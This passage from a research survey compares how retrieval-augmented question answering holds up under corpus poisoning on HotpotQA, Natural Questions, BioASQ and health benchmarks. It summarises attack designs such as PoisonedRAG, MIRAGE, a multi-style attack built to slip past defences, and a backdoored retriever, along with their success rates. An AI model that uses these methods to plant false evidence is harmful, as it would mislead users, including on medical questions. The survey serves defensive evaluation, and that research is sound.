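This assumes that the attacker tries to corrupt the fact at every step. If the attacker can target only one of the two facts, the chain survives exactly as often as that fact does. The longer chain still helps an attacker who knows which fact is easier to corrupt. If one fact would survive 80% of attempts and the other 50%, the attacker will target the second, and half of the chains will fail.

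It is also doubtful that the two facts fail independently, because a search that returns bad passages for one may well return bad passages for the other. Without assuming independence, the chain's survival rate can lie anywhere between 2p − 1 and p (or between 0 and p, if p is below one half). For p = 0.8, that is 60% to 80%.

Some errors don't change the answer. If a question asks whether two bands had the same number of members, and they had four and five, a false passage that changes four to three leaves the answer at "no". A system may also notice an error and recover. In one example from *PRO-Step* (2026), a baseline system called Reason-RAG searched for NBC when it needed CBS, repeated the same failed search four times and then invented an answer. PRO-Step, which uses another model to judge each step, caught the wrong conclusion early and changed its search. This is a single example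 chosen to illustrate the method, and the system itself made the mistake, but a false passage with the wrong name could plausibly start the same loop.

### Shortcuts that need only one passage

The p² rule is also too pessimistic when a model can answer from one passage. Two 2019 studies found that such shortcuts are far more common than the 6% in the HotpotQA creators' sample.

Min, Wallace and colleagues, in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that read each paragraph separately. It did about as well as systems built to combine paragraphs. People could also answer most questions without seeing all the paragraphs supposedly needed. Jiang and Bansal, in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, added passages that would lead a model to a wrong answer if it only matched words between the question and the text. The true answer remained valid, but the scores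 of strong models fell considerably.

The question about Hield, which asks for a team, shows how a shortcut can work. If only one passage mentions a player's current team, a model can answer "Sacramento Kings" without finding out who won the award. A false name in the tournament passage then has no effect, and the answer depends only on the passage about Hield, so it stays correct with probability p instead of p². A test that corrupts one of the two gold passages at random could therefore make HotpotQA look more robust than it is against an attacker who knows which passage matters.

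Both 2019 studies tested reader models trained on HotpotQA, so the models could learn the habits of its question writers. Current general-purpose models may use shortcuts less, or use different ones.

### PoisonedRAG, the standard test

Most research on corpus poisoning follows the experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds five short texts to the collection. Each text has one part meant to get it retrieved and another that supports the false answer. The attacker can't see the other texts in the collection or query the generator. In the harder version, the attacker also doesn't know which retriever the system uses.

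Zou and colleagues selected 100 questions with clear factual answers from each dataset and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question. The collections held 5,233,329 passages for HotpotQA and 2,681,468 for Natural Questions, and the retriever returned the top five passages. Without an attack, the system answered 80% of the HotpotQA questions and 70% of the Natural Questions correctly.

These are the results when the attacker doesn't know the retriever. The first two columns of figures show how often the system gave the false answer, and the last two show the share of retrieved passages that the attacker had planted. The generator is Google's PaLM 2 unless the table names another:

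| Test | HotpotQA, false answer | Natural Questions, false answer | HotpotQA, planted share | Natural Questions, planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 99% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Standard attack, GPT-4 | 93% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Standard attack, average of eight models | 97% | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| False texts not adapted for retrieval | 100% | 69% | 99% | 48% |
| Users reword the question | 93% | 87% | 100% | 83% |

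The standard attack succeeds so often that it can hardly show a difference between the benchmarks. When the attacker knows the retriever, the small difference in the eight-model average disappears, and the average success rate is about 96% on both.

The datasets differ most clearly in the row for false texts that the attacker had not adapted for retrieval. Nearly all of the passages retrieved for HotpotQA were still planted, compared with about half for Natural Questions. This is probably because HotpotQA's questions are longer. A question that combines details from two articles has no perfect match in a clean collection, because each gold passage covers only part of it. A false passage that answers the whole question mentions all the details, so it matches the question better than any true passage.

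*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same collections, with 100 questions from each dataset, and found an even wider gap. With a Llama model and no defence, unadapted false passages succeeded on 88% of the HotpotQA questions and 38% of those from Natural Questions. Its measure of success is stricter, since a reply that contains both the true and the false answer counts as a failed attack.

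### Why PoisonedRAG's figures are an upper range

The attacker in this experiment knows the exact question in advance, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess what people will ask. Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate on HotpotQA only from 99% to 93%, which suggests that the attacker doesn't need the exact wording, at least on that dataset. But the attacker still has to know which fact the user wants, and can't plant five texts for every possible question.

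The number of planted texts matters more. The attacker planted five texts and the retriever returned five, so on HotpotQA the model read only false passages and had none of the true facts it needed to combine. The experiment shows how easily false texts can fill the search results, but not whether a model that has both true facts can resist a false answer.

When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five passages, some had to be clean, and the attack succeeded less often. In their tests with five passages per prompt, the attack's success rate was very high only when more than three of the passages were false.

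In fact-checking, true passages help a good deal against ordinary false texts, but less against texts written to compete with them. *ADMIT*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), tested a system that had to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. With ten passages per claim and Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, five PoisonedRAG texts reversed 45% of the verdicts on FEVER, and a single text reversed 37%. ADMIT's own attack, which tests its false texts against stand-ins for the true evidence, reversed 73% with five texts and 58% with one.

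Some newer attacks need only one text per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses this limit to make the attack easier to carry out and harder to notice, and reports better results than earlier attacks. Chang, Li and colleagues also plant a single document in *One Shot Dominance*, and criticise earlier attacks for needing several documents or working only on simple questions. The high success rate on HotpotQA therefore doesn't establish whether poisoning works on complex questions in general.

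Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. Giving the models a single false passage per question lowered their F1 below what they scored with no passages. On Natural Questions, adding ordinary search results next to the false passage helped little. They suggest that the number of false passages matters more than their share of the prompt. The added results may also have helped little because many of them didn't contain the answer.

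### False evidence in several styles

Five passages that support the same false answer tend to resemble each other, and some defences look for such groups. Chen, Wei and colleagues designed an attack to avoid this resemblance. Four of its passages support the false answer in different styles and with different arguments, and the fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer without naming that answer.

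They compared it with PoisonedRAG on three open-weight models (a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral). Each model ran without a defence and with eight different ones. These are some of the average success rates on HotpotQA when the attacker doesn't know the retriever:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| TrustRAG | 2.3% | 29.0% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2.3% | 26.3% |
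| RAGuard | 5.7% | 63.7% |
| Astute RAG | 48.0% | 63.0% |
| Average of all nine set-ups | 53.4% | 67.4% |

TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG look for clusters of similar passages. RAGuard removes passages with unusual wording or a suspiciously close match to the question, and Astute RAG compares the passages with the model's own knowledge. The new attack is better than PoisonedRAG at getting past these filters, but it hardly improves on PoisonedRAG when there is no defence, because PoisonedRAG already succeeds about 90% of the time.

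Replacing one supporting passage with the passage that casts doubt also raised the average success rate by 6 to 7 points across both datasets when the budget was two to five passages.

On Natural Questions, the average over all nine set-ups rose from 54.1% with PoisonedRAG to 60.6% with the new attack. PoisonedRAG therefore did about equally well on the two benchmarks when the average included defended systems. The new attack did seven points better on HotpotQA, but with only 100 questions per dataset, this is weak evidence that two-step questions are more vulnerable. Each supporting passage also had to make the false answer clear by itself, so the new attack bypasses the chain of facts, as PoisonedRAG does. The study included no closed commercial models, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would fare.

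### Systems that search repeatedly

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on ReAct, a search agent in which a language model writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. The attack succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions and 58% of those from HotpotQA. In the ordinary system, it had succeeded more often on HotpotQA.

The likely explanation is that the agent breaks the question up. A false text about "the team of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP" closely matches the full question, but it competes with good true passages when the agent asks only who won the award, and again when it asks which team the winner, Hield, plays for. Some of the agent's runs may also have reached the step limit without an answer, which would lower the success rate without improving accuracy.

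However, step-by-step search gives an attacker other ways to interfere. A false name in an early result can make the agent search for the wrong person, as in the Curry example. The retriever may also be unsafe, since many developers download a ready-made one instead of training their own.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studied an agent with a tampered retriever, which worked normally on most questions but returned poor results when a question contained a certain trigger. The collection contained no planted or altered documents, so the experiment measures what happens when a system can't find the true evidence, not whether false statements mislead it.

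They tested 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks. The table compares the same tampered retriever without and with the trigger, for a retriever based on the embedding model E5:

| Attack | Measure | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide useful evidence | F1 | 54.0 → 25.6 | 72.4 → 46.7 |
| Return one unrelated document every time | F1 | 57.0 → 28.1 | 71.2 → 48.7 |
| Return one unrelated document every time | Searches per question | 2.2 → 3.0 | 1.6 → 2.5 |

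The agent's score fell by about half on HotpotQA and about a third on TriviaQA. When the attack used an unrelated article on Pavia Cathedral, the agent ran about one more search per question, but the extra searches did not correct its answers. The strongest version of the attack meant to prolong the search raised the number of searches by 79% on HotpotQA and 88% on TriviaQA, and F1 fell by 29 and 24 points respectively.

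The difference between the benchmarks was larger on questions that already contained the trigger word. On 90 such questions from each benchmark, F1 fell by 31 to 35 points on HotpotQA and 14 to 16 points on TriviaQA, depending on the retriever.

Xu, Hua and Xiao link HotpotQA's larger losses to its need for evidence from several documents. When the retriever hid the evidence, the TriviaQA score fell to 65% of its original value. The p² rule would then give 42% (0.65²) for HotpotQA, close to the actual 47%. This is only a rough check, because F1 isn't the probability that a fact survives and the two benchmarks' questions cover different things. Models' better memory for TriviaQA answers could also explain part of the difference.

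### HotpotQA with noisy passages

Attacks that supply a false final answer don't show what happens when the gold passages themselves go wrong. *Magic Mushroom*, a benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), comes closer to testing this. It has 7,468 items from Natural Questions and 3,925 from HotpotQA, and gives the model ten passages per question. Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of gold passages with a mixture of four kinds of noise:

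- passages with important facts changed, which they call "distracting" and this report calls counterfactual
- passages of low quality, with false details, little information or broken formatting
- true passages on the same topic that don't help with the answer
- passages on unrelated topics.

About a third of the noise belonged to the first kind. GPT-4 graded each answer, and the grades became a score from 0 to 100. The last two models in the table are Llama models that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek R1:

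| Model | Natural Questions: no passages | All gold | All noise | HotpotQA: no passages | All gold | All noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 84.1 | 18.0 | 25.1 | 84.1 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.8 | 81.9 | 28.9 | 47.7 | 90.9 | 65.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 27.5 | 84.1 | 22.7 | 27.9 | 83.9 | 44.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 54.1 | 84.2 | 28.0 | 51.1 | 89.0 | 55.1 |

HotpotQA's much greater robustness in this comparison is misleading. All four models scored higher on HotpotQA with only noisy passages than with no passages, and Llama 3.1 8B's score doubled. Pure noise couldn't have produced these gains, so many of the noisy passages must still have contained useful evidence.

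The instructions for making the false passages probably explain this. For Natural Questions, GPT-4 was given the question and its answer and told to replace the facts that mattered for the answer. For HotpotQA, it was given only the document and told to change important words in it. In one example, a radio station that plays Hindi and regional music becomes one that plays only Hindi music. This would make the answer wrong for a question about the station's music, but not for one about its location. With two passages and several facts in each, such changes could easily miss the facts the question depends on.

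The scores with partial noise fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.3 on HotpotQA with 60% noise, slightly better than with none. On Natural Questions, its score fell from 81.9 to 75.0 with only 50% noise. Epi-Scale's results are also of limited use here because they mix HotpotQA with two other datasets.

### SQuAD and HotpotQA as irrelevant text grows

A comparison with SQuAD points the other way. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, took 200 questions from each benchmark and kept a piece of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) around the answer. They then put text from other questions in front of it until the prompt's context was up to eight times as long. The added text contained nothing false about the question and never included the answer. These are the exact-match scores:

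| Model | Benchmark | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA | 57.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | SQuAD | 63.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | HotpotQA | 50.5% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | SQuAD | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 52.0% |

GPT-4.1 lost 27 points on HotpotQA and 6.5 on SQuAD. The abstract describes the HotpotQA loss as nearly twice as large, but by these scores it is about four times as large for GPT-4.1 and ten times as large for the smaller model.

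Dhara and Sheth offer a simple model of why this happens. If a language model spreads its attention evenly over the text, the useful part receives a share of |s| / L, where |s| is its length and L is the length of the whole context. The probability of correctly answering a question that needs k pieces of evidence is then proportional to (|s| / L)ᵏ. When the context grows from 256 to 2,048 tokens, this formula predicts that accuracy will fall to an eighth of its original level for questions that need one fact, and to a sixty-fourth for those that need two. The actual losses were much smaller, so the formula predicts at best the direction of the effect.

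The p² rule doesn't fit either. GPT-4.1 kept 90% of its SQuAD score, so the rule predicts about 81% for questions that need two facts, but the model kept only 53% on HotpotQA. Something else must have added to the loss, probably the way Dhara and Sheth cut the text. They used only one piece around the answer, and in HotpotQA the other fact needed is often in a different paragraph. For the question about Hield, the model might get the passage with his team but not the one that identifies him as the MVP.

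In the shortest version, the model could still guess "Sacramento Kings" because no other team appears in the text. That shortcut no longer works once the context includes passages from other HotpotQA questions that name other teams. SQuAD questions are less prone to this problem because their wording usually points to the right paragraph. Part of the large drop on HotpotQA may therefore come from lost shortcuts and missing evidence rather than a failure to combine two facts. Repeating the experiment with both gold paragraphs intact at every length would show how much of the drop this explains.

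## What happens on biomedical questions such as BioASQ's?

In the main poisoning experiment on BioASQ, one false document led to a false answer on about 59% of the questions. The attacker knew which fact to falsify but had not seen the question. The benchmark MedRGB also uses BioASQ questions, but most other tests with false medical evidence use different material, such as health myths or clinical trials. In several of these tests, one false document overrode the model's medical knowledge, and the little evidence available suggests that medical training doesn't prevent this.

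### How biomedical text differs

BioASQ's documents are mostly abstracts of research papers, and are longer than the passages in most poisoning experiments. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1,484 characters for BioASQ documents, against 268 for HotpotQA and 472 for Natural Questions. An abstract usually reports several findings, so one false finding can sit among many true statements.

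Changing a single word can make a finding false. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which vitamin A significantly increased serum iron compared with placebo. The false version has "decreases" instead, and the dataset contains 6,962 false claims of this kind. A reader who doesn't know the trial can't spot the reversal from the text alone, whereas a crude name swap in a TriviaQA passage can leave absurdities such as "Amritsar, Illinois".

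More than a quarter of BioASQ's questions are yes/no questions, and negating a passage reverses the answer it supports. An abstract altered to say that CpG islands do not colocalise with transcription start sites supports "no" as clearly as the original supports "yes". On a trivia question, a negation such as "Jack Higgins did not write it" removes an answer without supplying another. Clinical questions often have a third possible answer, that the treatments do not differ, and a false passage can then report an effect where none exists. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) used 203 questions that compare treatments, and "no difference" was the correct answer to 46.3% of them.

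*MedHopper* (Taktashov, Biziukova and colleagues, 2026) lists synonyms, rare entities and ambiguous abbreviations among the known difficulties of biomedical question answering. A true abstract that uses a different name for a gene than the question does may rank below a false one that repeats the question's wording. Synonyms also complicate scoring. The MedHopper system answered 55% of 1,000 biomedical questions correctly by exact match, but some of the answers marked wrong differed from the answer key in wording or precision, such as naming a chromosome when the key gave a particular band on it.

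A biomedical passage can be false even if its author was honest. The clinical dataset with the vitamin A example also contains 395 claims about medical practices that later evidence overturned. BioASQ contains few conflicts of this kind because its experts avoid controversial questions.

### One false document among 40,100

Chen, He and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on BioASQ. In each trial, they added one false document to a collection of about 40,100, asked a question and then removed the document. One such document claimed that pyknons, short patterns that recur in DNA, are randomly distributed. A general-purpose retriever returned five documents, and GPT-4o mini answered from them. GPT-5 mini then judged whether the answer was both wrong and consistent with the false document.

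The MIRAGE paper compared its attack with older ones, including PoisonedRAG, which normally needs the exact question but here had to use guesses instead.

The retriever returned MIRAGE's document for 75.7% of the questions, and the paper gives a success rate of 78.3%. An attack can't succeed more often than the retriever returns its document, so the second figure can't be a share of all questions. It is the share of retrieved cases, since 593 successes in 757 cases give exactly the published 78.34%. The success rate over all questions is therefore

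0.757 × 0.7834 ≈ 0.593

or 59.3%. For PoisonedRAG, the rates are 69.6% and 56.3%, which give 39.2%. The same calculation changes what the results with more documents mean:

| | 5 documents | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE: false document retrieved | 75.7% | 85.9% | 95.1% |
| MIRAGE: success if retrieved | 78.3% | 68.1% | 62.8% |
| **MIRAGE: success over all questions** | 59.3% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
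| PoisonedRAG: false document retrieved | 69.6% | 84.3% | 93.0% |
| PoisonedRAG: success if retrieved | 56.3% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| **PoisonedRAG: success over all questions** | 39.2% | 38.9% | 40.1% |

Chen, He and colleagues conclude that the additional harmless documents dilute the false one, and that this weakens PoisonedRAG more. But a longer list of results is also more likely to include the false document. The two effects almost exactly cancel, so both attacks produce false answers just as often when the system reads 20 documents as when it reads five.

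#### What the attacker knows

The question is only partly "unknown" in these trials, because the attacker knows which fact the user will ask about but not the wording. The attacker starts from the correct document and the correct answer, and invents questions that lead to that answer. The invented questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the real ones (1 would mean identical vectors), while invented questions for other facts reached 0.43 at most.

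In a harder version, the attacker knows the document but not which of its facts the question is about. The retriever returned MIRAGE's document for 40.2% of the questions, and 46.8% of those attacks succeeded, for an overall success rate of 18.8%. PoisonedRAG's overall rate was 8.5%. These figures are probably a better guide to how well an attacker could spread falsehoods about a subject in general. The higher figures from the easier version apply to someone who wants to change one particular answer, such as whether a certain drug works.

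#### How far to trust the 59%

The success rate depends on how much true evidence the collection contains. When Chen, He and colleagues raised the number of correct documents per question from one to five, MIRAGE's success in retrieved cases fell from 78.3% to 63.0%. The retriever also returned the false document less often, so overall success must have been below 48%. This matters for BioASQ because its questions have about ten relevant documents on average. Some of these may have been in the collection from the start, since the collection has about ten documents per question. Raising the number of false documents to five increased success in retrieved cases to 90.2%.

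The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. GPT-5 mini's judgements closely matched human ones, but that comparison used answers about news events, not biomedicine. An older classifier, which tests whether one text follows from another, put the success rate on BioASQ at only 10.4% for MIRAGE and 10.9% for PoisonedRAG. Its judgements matched human ones poorly on the news answers, so GPT-5 mini's are probably much more accurate. Having biomedical experts check a few hundred BioASQ answers would make the 59% figure more credible.

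The result does not seem to depend on a particular system. Combining the retriever with keyword search lowered overall success only to 56.9%, and re-ranking the results lowered it to 56.6%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o mini as the generator, it gave the false answer in 85.9% of retrieved cases. When Chen, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to pick out the planted documents, it flagged only 2.6% of them.

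### Do long documents make an attack harder?

Chen, He and colleagues argue that benchmarks with short documents, such as HotpotQA, make poisoning look too easy because a false claim has little surrounding text to compete with. They did not attack a short-document benchmark themselves. But they did run the same attacks on two sets with longer documents than BioASQ's: FinQA (financial reports) and TiEBe (news events). If length protects a system, attacks should succeed least often on TiEBe. These are the success rates over all questions, again calculated by multiplying the two published rates:

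| | BioASQ | FinQA | TiEBe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average document, in characters | 1,484 | 3,973 | 8,295 |
| Documents in the collection | 40,100 | 2,110 | 3,110 |
| MIRAGE, fact known | 59.3% | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, fact known | 39.2% | 83.3% | 54.3% |
| MIRAGE, fact unknown | 18.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, fact unknown | 8.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |

When the attacker knew the fact, both attacks did worst on BioASQ, which has the shortest documents. One reason is that its collection is 13 to 19 times as large as the other two, so the false document competed with more documents for retrieval. But the argument about length concerns what happens after retrieval. At that stage, MIRAGE succeeded in 78.3% of cases on BioASQ, 95.8% on FinQA and 74.8% on TiEBe, so its success rate did not decline steadily.

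The figures fit the argument better when the attacker doesn't know which fact to falsify. MIRAGE's success rate after retrieval was then 46.8% on BioASQ, 42.7% on FinQA and 17.5% on TiEBe. But TiEBe's long news articles contain more facts than BioASQ's abstracts, so an attacker who has to guess is more likely to falsify the wrong ones.

The claim that short documents exaggerate the danger is plausible but unproven, and PoisonedRAG's near-perfect results on HotpotQA don't settle it. That experiment used five false texts per question instead of one and gave the attacker the exact question. Either difference could explain why the attack did so much worse on BioASQ. A fair test would cut the same documents to different lengths and change nothing else.

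### Health questions with one false page

In MIRAGE, the false document usually appeared alongside true ones. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, measured what happens when a false document is the only one. Their 49 questions come from the health misinformation tracks of TREC, a series of search-engine competitions, rather than from BioASQ. Of these, 22 are about treatments for COVID-19 and 27 are about other treatments.

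Each question comes with real web pages or news articles that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. Amirshahi and colleagues added false texts that language models had written for an earlier study. In one type, the model had reversed the facts in a helpful page. In another, it had argued for the wrong answer from scratch. These are the shares of correct answers from three of the six models, for neutrally worded questions:

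| Document in the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General health** | | | |
| None | 81.6% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Helpful page | 98.7% | 98.2% | 93.9% |
| Harmful page | 43.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Reversed facts | 37.1% | 34.5% | 27.9% |
| Written from scratch | 2.6% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| **COVID-19** | | | |
| None | 86.3% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| Helpful page | 94.8% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
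| Harmful page | 80.2% | 70.3% | 57.9% |
| Reversed facts | 82.9% | 78.8% | 64.3% |
| Written from scratch | 31.1% | 19.2% | 19.2% |

Each question has only two possible answers, that the treatment works or that it doesn't, so GPT-5's 2.6% accuracy is far worse than guessing. It must have repeated the text's false conclusion almost every time. On general health questions, false text misled it almost as often as it misled Llama 3 8B, a far smaller and older model.

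Real harmful web pages did less damage than texts written from scratch to support one wrong answer. Web pages can be vague or mix good advice with bad, so they may support a wrong answer less directly. Tests that use only invented documents may therefore overstate the danger from the misinformation people ordinarily find online, though not the danger from a deliberate attack.

All three models resisted false texts better on COVID-19 questions than on the others. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models especially hard against misinformation about the pandemic. The harmful documents also came from different sources, news articles for COVID-19 and general web pages for the rest, but this can't fully explain the gap, which also appears with texts written from scratch. With so few questions, some of the gap may come from which treatments each set included.

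The wording of the question mattered most when the prompt contained no document. GPT-5's accuracy on general health questions fell from 81.6% to 66.7% when the question presupposed the wrong answer, for example by attributing it to the user's doctor. With a helpful page in the prompt, accuracy was 98.7% for both wordings.

#### Adding true evidence

Amirshahi and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with mixtures of true and false documents. On general health questions that leaned towards the right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 92.5% without any documents and 1.7% with a false text written from scratch. Adding a helpful page raised the score to 39.1% when the page came first and 45.0% when it came second.

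Accuracy depended strongly on the balance of helpful and false passages. GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question correctly when given eight helpful passages and two false ones, but only 4.35% of general health questions when given two helpful passages and eight false ones from texts written from scratch.

In a more realistic version, a ranking model chose the ten best passages from the whole collection. About 94% of its choices for general health were false texts written by language models, and GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of the neutral questions correctly. But the collection contained six such texts for every helpful page. Together with the real harmful pages, they made up about 87% of the documents before ranking, a higher share than in all but a few real collections. The percentages for these ten-passage tests also seem to rest on about 23 questions, since 4.35% is one out of 23 and 13.0% is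 three.

### Medical benchmarks that define "false" differently

Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, introduced MedRGB, which has 3,480 questions from four datasets, including 618 yes/no questions from BioASQ. They took the questions from the MIRAGE benchmark, which Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, built from five medical datasets. The MIRAGE benchmark is unrelated to the attack of the same name.

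To create the false documents, GPT-4o wrote a smaller question about each retrieved document, chose a wrong answer and changed the document as little as possible to support it. Each tested model had to answer the smaller questions and the main one, with a warning that some documents might contain errors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B all became less accurate on the main questions as the share of false documents rose, and they usually accepted the false statements as true. GPT-3.5 detected the most errors but had the lowest accuracy, so detecting errors evidently doesn't guarantee a right answer.

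Ngo and colleagues also found that false documents did less harm than irrelevant ones, and suggest that the models drew useful information from the false documents. They may well be right, since a small edit leaves most of an abstract intact and the false detail may not affect the main yes/no question. But the comparison is unfair because, in the test with irrelevant documents, models could reply "Insufficient Information", which scored as wrong. GPT-4o mini answered 82.9% of the BioASQ questions correctly without documents and only 9.4% with five irrelevant ones, mostly because it chose that reply. When one of the five documents was relevant, its score rose to 60.8%.

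Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*, ran a test of "counterfactual robustness" that is less relevant than its name suggests. It doesn't use BioASQ or any other question answering set. Their systems retrieve solved examples from training data instead of passages, and a counterfactual example is one with the wrong label. These are the scores on three of the eight datasets, as F1 in percent:

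| Retrieved examples | BioNLI | SemClass | Social circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| All labels correct | 91.2 | 79.3 | 81.4 |
| 20% wrong | 87.6 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| 80% wrong | 60.1 | 75.7 | 13.3 |
| All wrong | 58.5 | 77.7 | 0 |

BioNLI tests whether one biomedical statement follows from another, SemClass is a text classification set, and the third column comes from a private dataset about patients' social circumstances. The results range from a total collapse in performance to almost no effect. Li and colleagues suggest that even a mislabelled example can help by showing the model what form the answer should take. These results probably don't carry over to BioASQ, because a false abstract offers no such help to a model that can already answer questions.

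Mo and colleagues went further by replacing the real treatment in both the trial reports and the questions, which came from Cochrane reviews that summarise clinical trials. The substitute was an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an object such as a bowling ball or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models then had to classify the outcome as higher, lower or no different with the substitute, or the evidence as too uncertain to tell.

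The models chose "uncertain" more often for the fake treatments when they weren't given the trial reports. With the reports, they mostly answered as if the treatments were real. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the average rise in "uncertain" answers over the original questions was under 13 percentage points for every model. In some of the written reasoning, a model noticed something odd and explained it away. For example, one model decided that a SIM card might be "a type of flat, possibly absorbable" material.

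A model that reports the studies' results is arguably doing its job, since the question asks what the studies show, as in the faithfulness tests described earlier. But a doctor who read a trial of mustard gas as a treatment would at least comment on the choice of treatment.

### Do medical models or curated sources help?

Extra medical training did not make a model more resistant to false medical claims in the only direct comparison covered here. Mo and colleagues tested HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5 7B, and found it no more likely to question fake treatments than general models. They tested only one small medical model, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from better medical training.

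Medical models also did worse than a general model with ordinary documents. In MedRGB, Meditron 70B, which has medical training, answered 68.8% of the BioASQ questions correctly without documents and 74.0% to 79.8% with them. The general model Llama 3 70B scored 82.9% without documents and 84.6% to 89.3% with them. A smaller medical model, PMC-Llama 13B, stayed at about 64% whatever documents it received. Such a model might look robust to false documents only because it doesn't use documents at all. Part of the gap is probably because Meditron and PMC-Llama are older than Llama 3 and can read less text at once. Ngo and colleagues did not test either medical model on the false documents.

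A specialised retriever is another option. In *Improving medical reasoning through retrieval and self-reflection with retrieval-augmented large language models*, Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024) argue that general retrieval methods often fetch the wrong documents for biomedical questions. Their system, Self-BioRAG, uses a retriever trained on 255 million pairs of PubMed searches and articles, and a generator trained to judge whether a document is relevant and whether it supports the answer. These checks could filter out distractors, but a well-written false abstract would pass both because it is relevant and supports the false answer. Jeong and colleagues did not test the system with false passages.

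Restricting the search to a curated source such as PubMed seems more promising. MIRAGE's attacker publishes a document where the system will automatically collect it, such as on a forum or social media. To reach a system that reads only PubMed, an attacker would have to get a false paper into an indexed journal. Self-BioRAG's copy of PubMed also has 36.5 million documents, about 900 times as many as the collection in the experiment. Most of them are irrelevant to any given question, but a common disease may have thousands of true abstracts that could outrank a false one. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps, because Chen, He and colleagues tested only the small collection.

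Restricting retrieval to a curated collection lowers accuracy when the system reads only a few documents. In MedRGB, GPT-4o mini answered 89.0% of the BioASQ questions correctly with five summaries of web pages and 85.3% with five documents from a collection of PubMed abstracts, textbooks, clinical articles and Wikipedia. With 20 documents, the figures were 90.0% for the web summaries and 90.5% for the curated collection. A developer could therefore use the curated collection without losing accuracy if the model reads more documents.

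A model that searches the open web must also judge which sites to trust. In a hand-picked demonstration outside medicine, Chen, He and colleagues inserted an invented news page into the search results of GPT-5 in thinking mode. The page contradicted a Reuters report on a plane crash, and GPT-5 chose the invented version, partly because the page cited official bulletins that did not exist.

Curation does not remove papers that were sound when published but are now outdated. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with outdated documents in four fields. Without documents, the model answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly in each field. The outdated documents misled it on 74 of 83 medical questions, but 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in programming and 2 of 15 in policy. The samples outside medicine are too small to rank those three fields, but the gap between them and medicine is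 too large to be due to chance.

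## Which benchmark suffers most when all are tested the same way?

None of the studies covered here shows which of the four benchmarks suffers most from false passages. One study tests all four the same way, and models score highest on TriviaQA and lowest on HotpotQA. But half of its passages don't contain an answer, and it counts the altered answer as correct, so the order mostly reflects how many answers the models already knew.

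### Four passages for every question

The study is by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *UniKnow*. Its first version, from February 2025, had the title *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, and the revision of May 2025 has different models and fewer BioASQ items. The test pairs each question with four passages of about 100 words and shows the model one at a time. One question asks which film had "Do You Know Where You're Going To?" as its theme:

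| Passage | Content | Answer counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The song is the theme from *Mahogany* | Mahogany |
| Substituted | The song is the theme from *Topaz* | Topaz |
| Random | A definition of the Turkish currency | Mahogany |
| Retrieved without the answer | Songs by John Rzeznik for another film | Mahogany |

Llama 3 70B chose the substitute answers. The random passage comes from another question in the same dataset, and the retrieved one is the best match in Wikipedia that doesn't contain the answer. Overall accuracy is the average over the four:

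A = ¼ (A_original + A_substituted + A_random + A_retrieved)

A perfect reader with no memory would get the first two right and the last two wrong, for a score of 0.5. A perfect reader that also recalled a share m of the answers would score 0.5 + m/2, so anything above 0.5 has to come from memory or luck.

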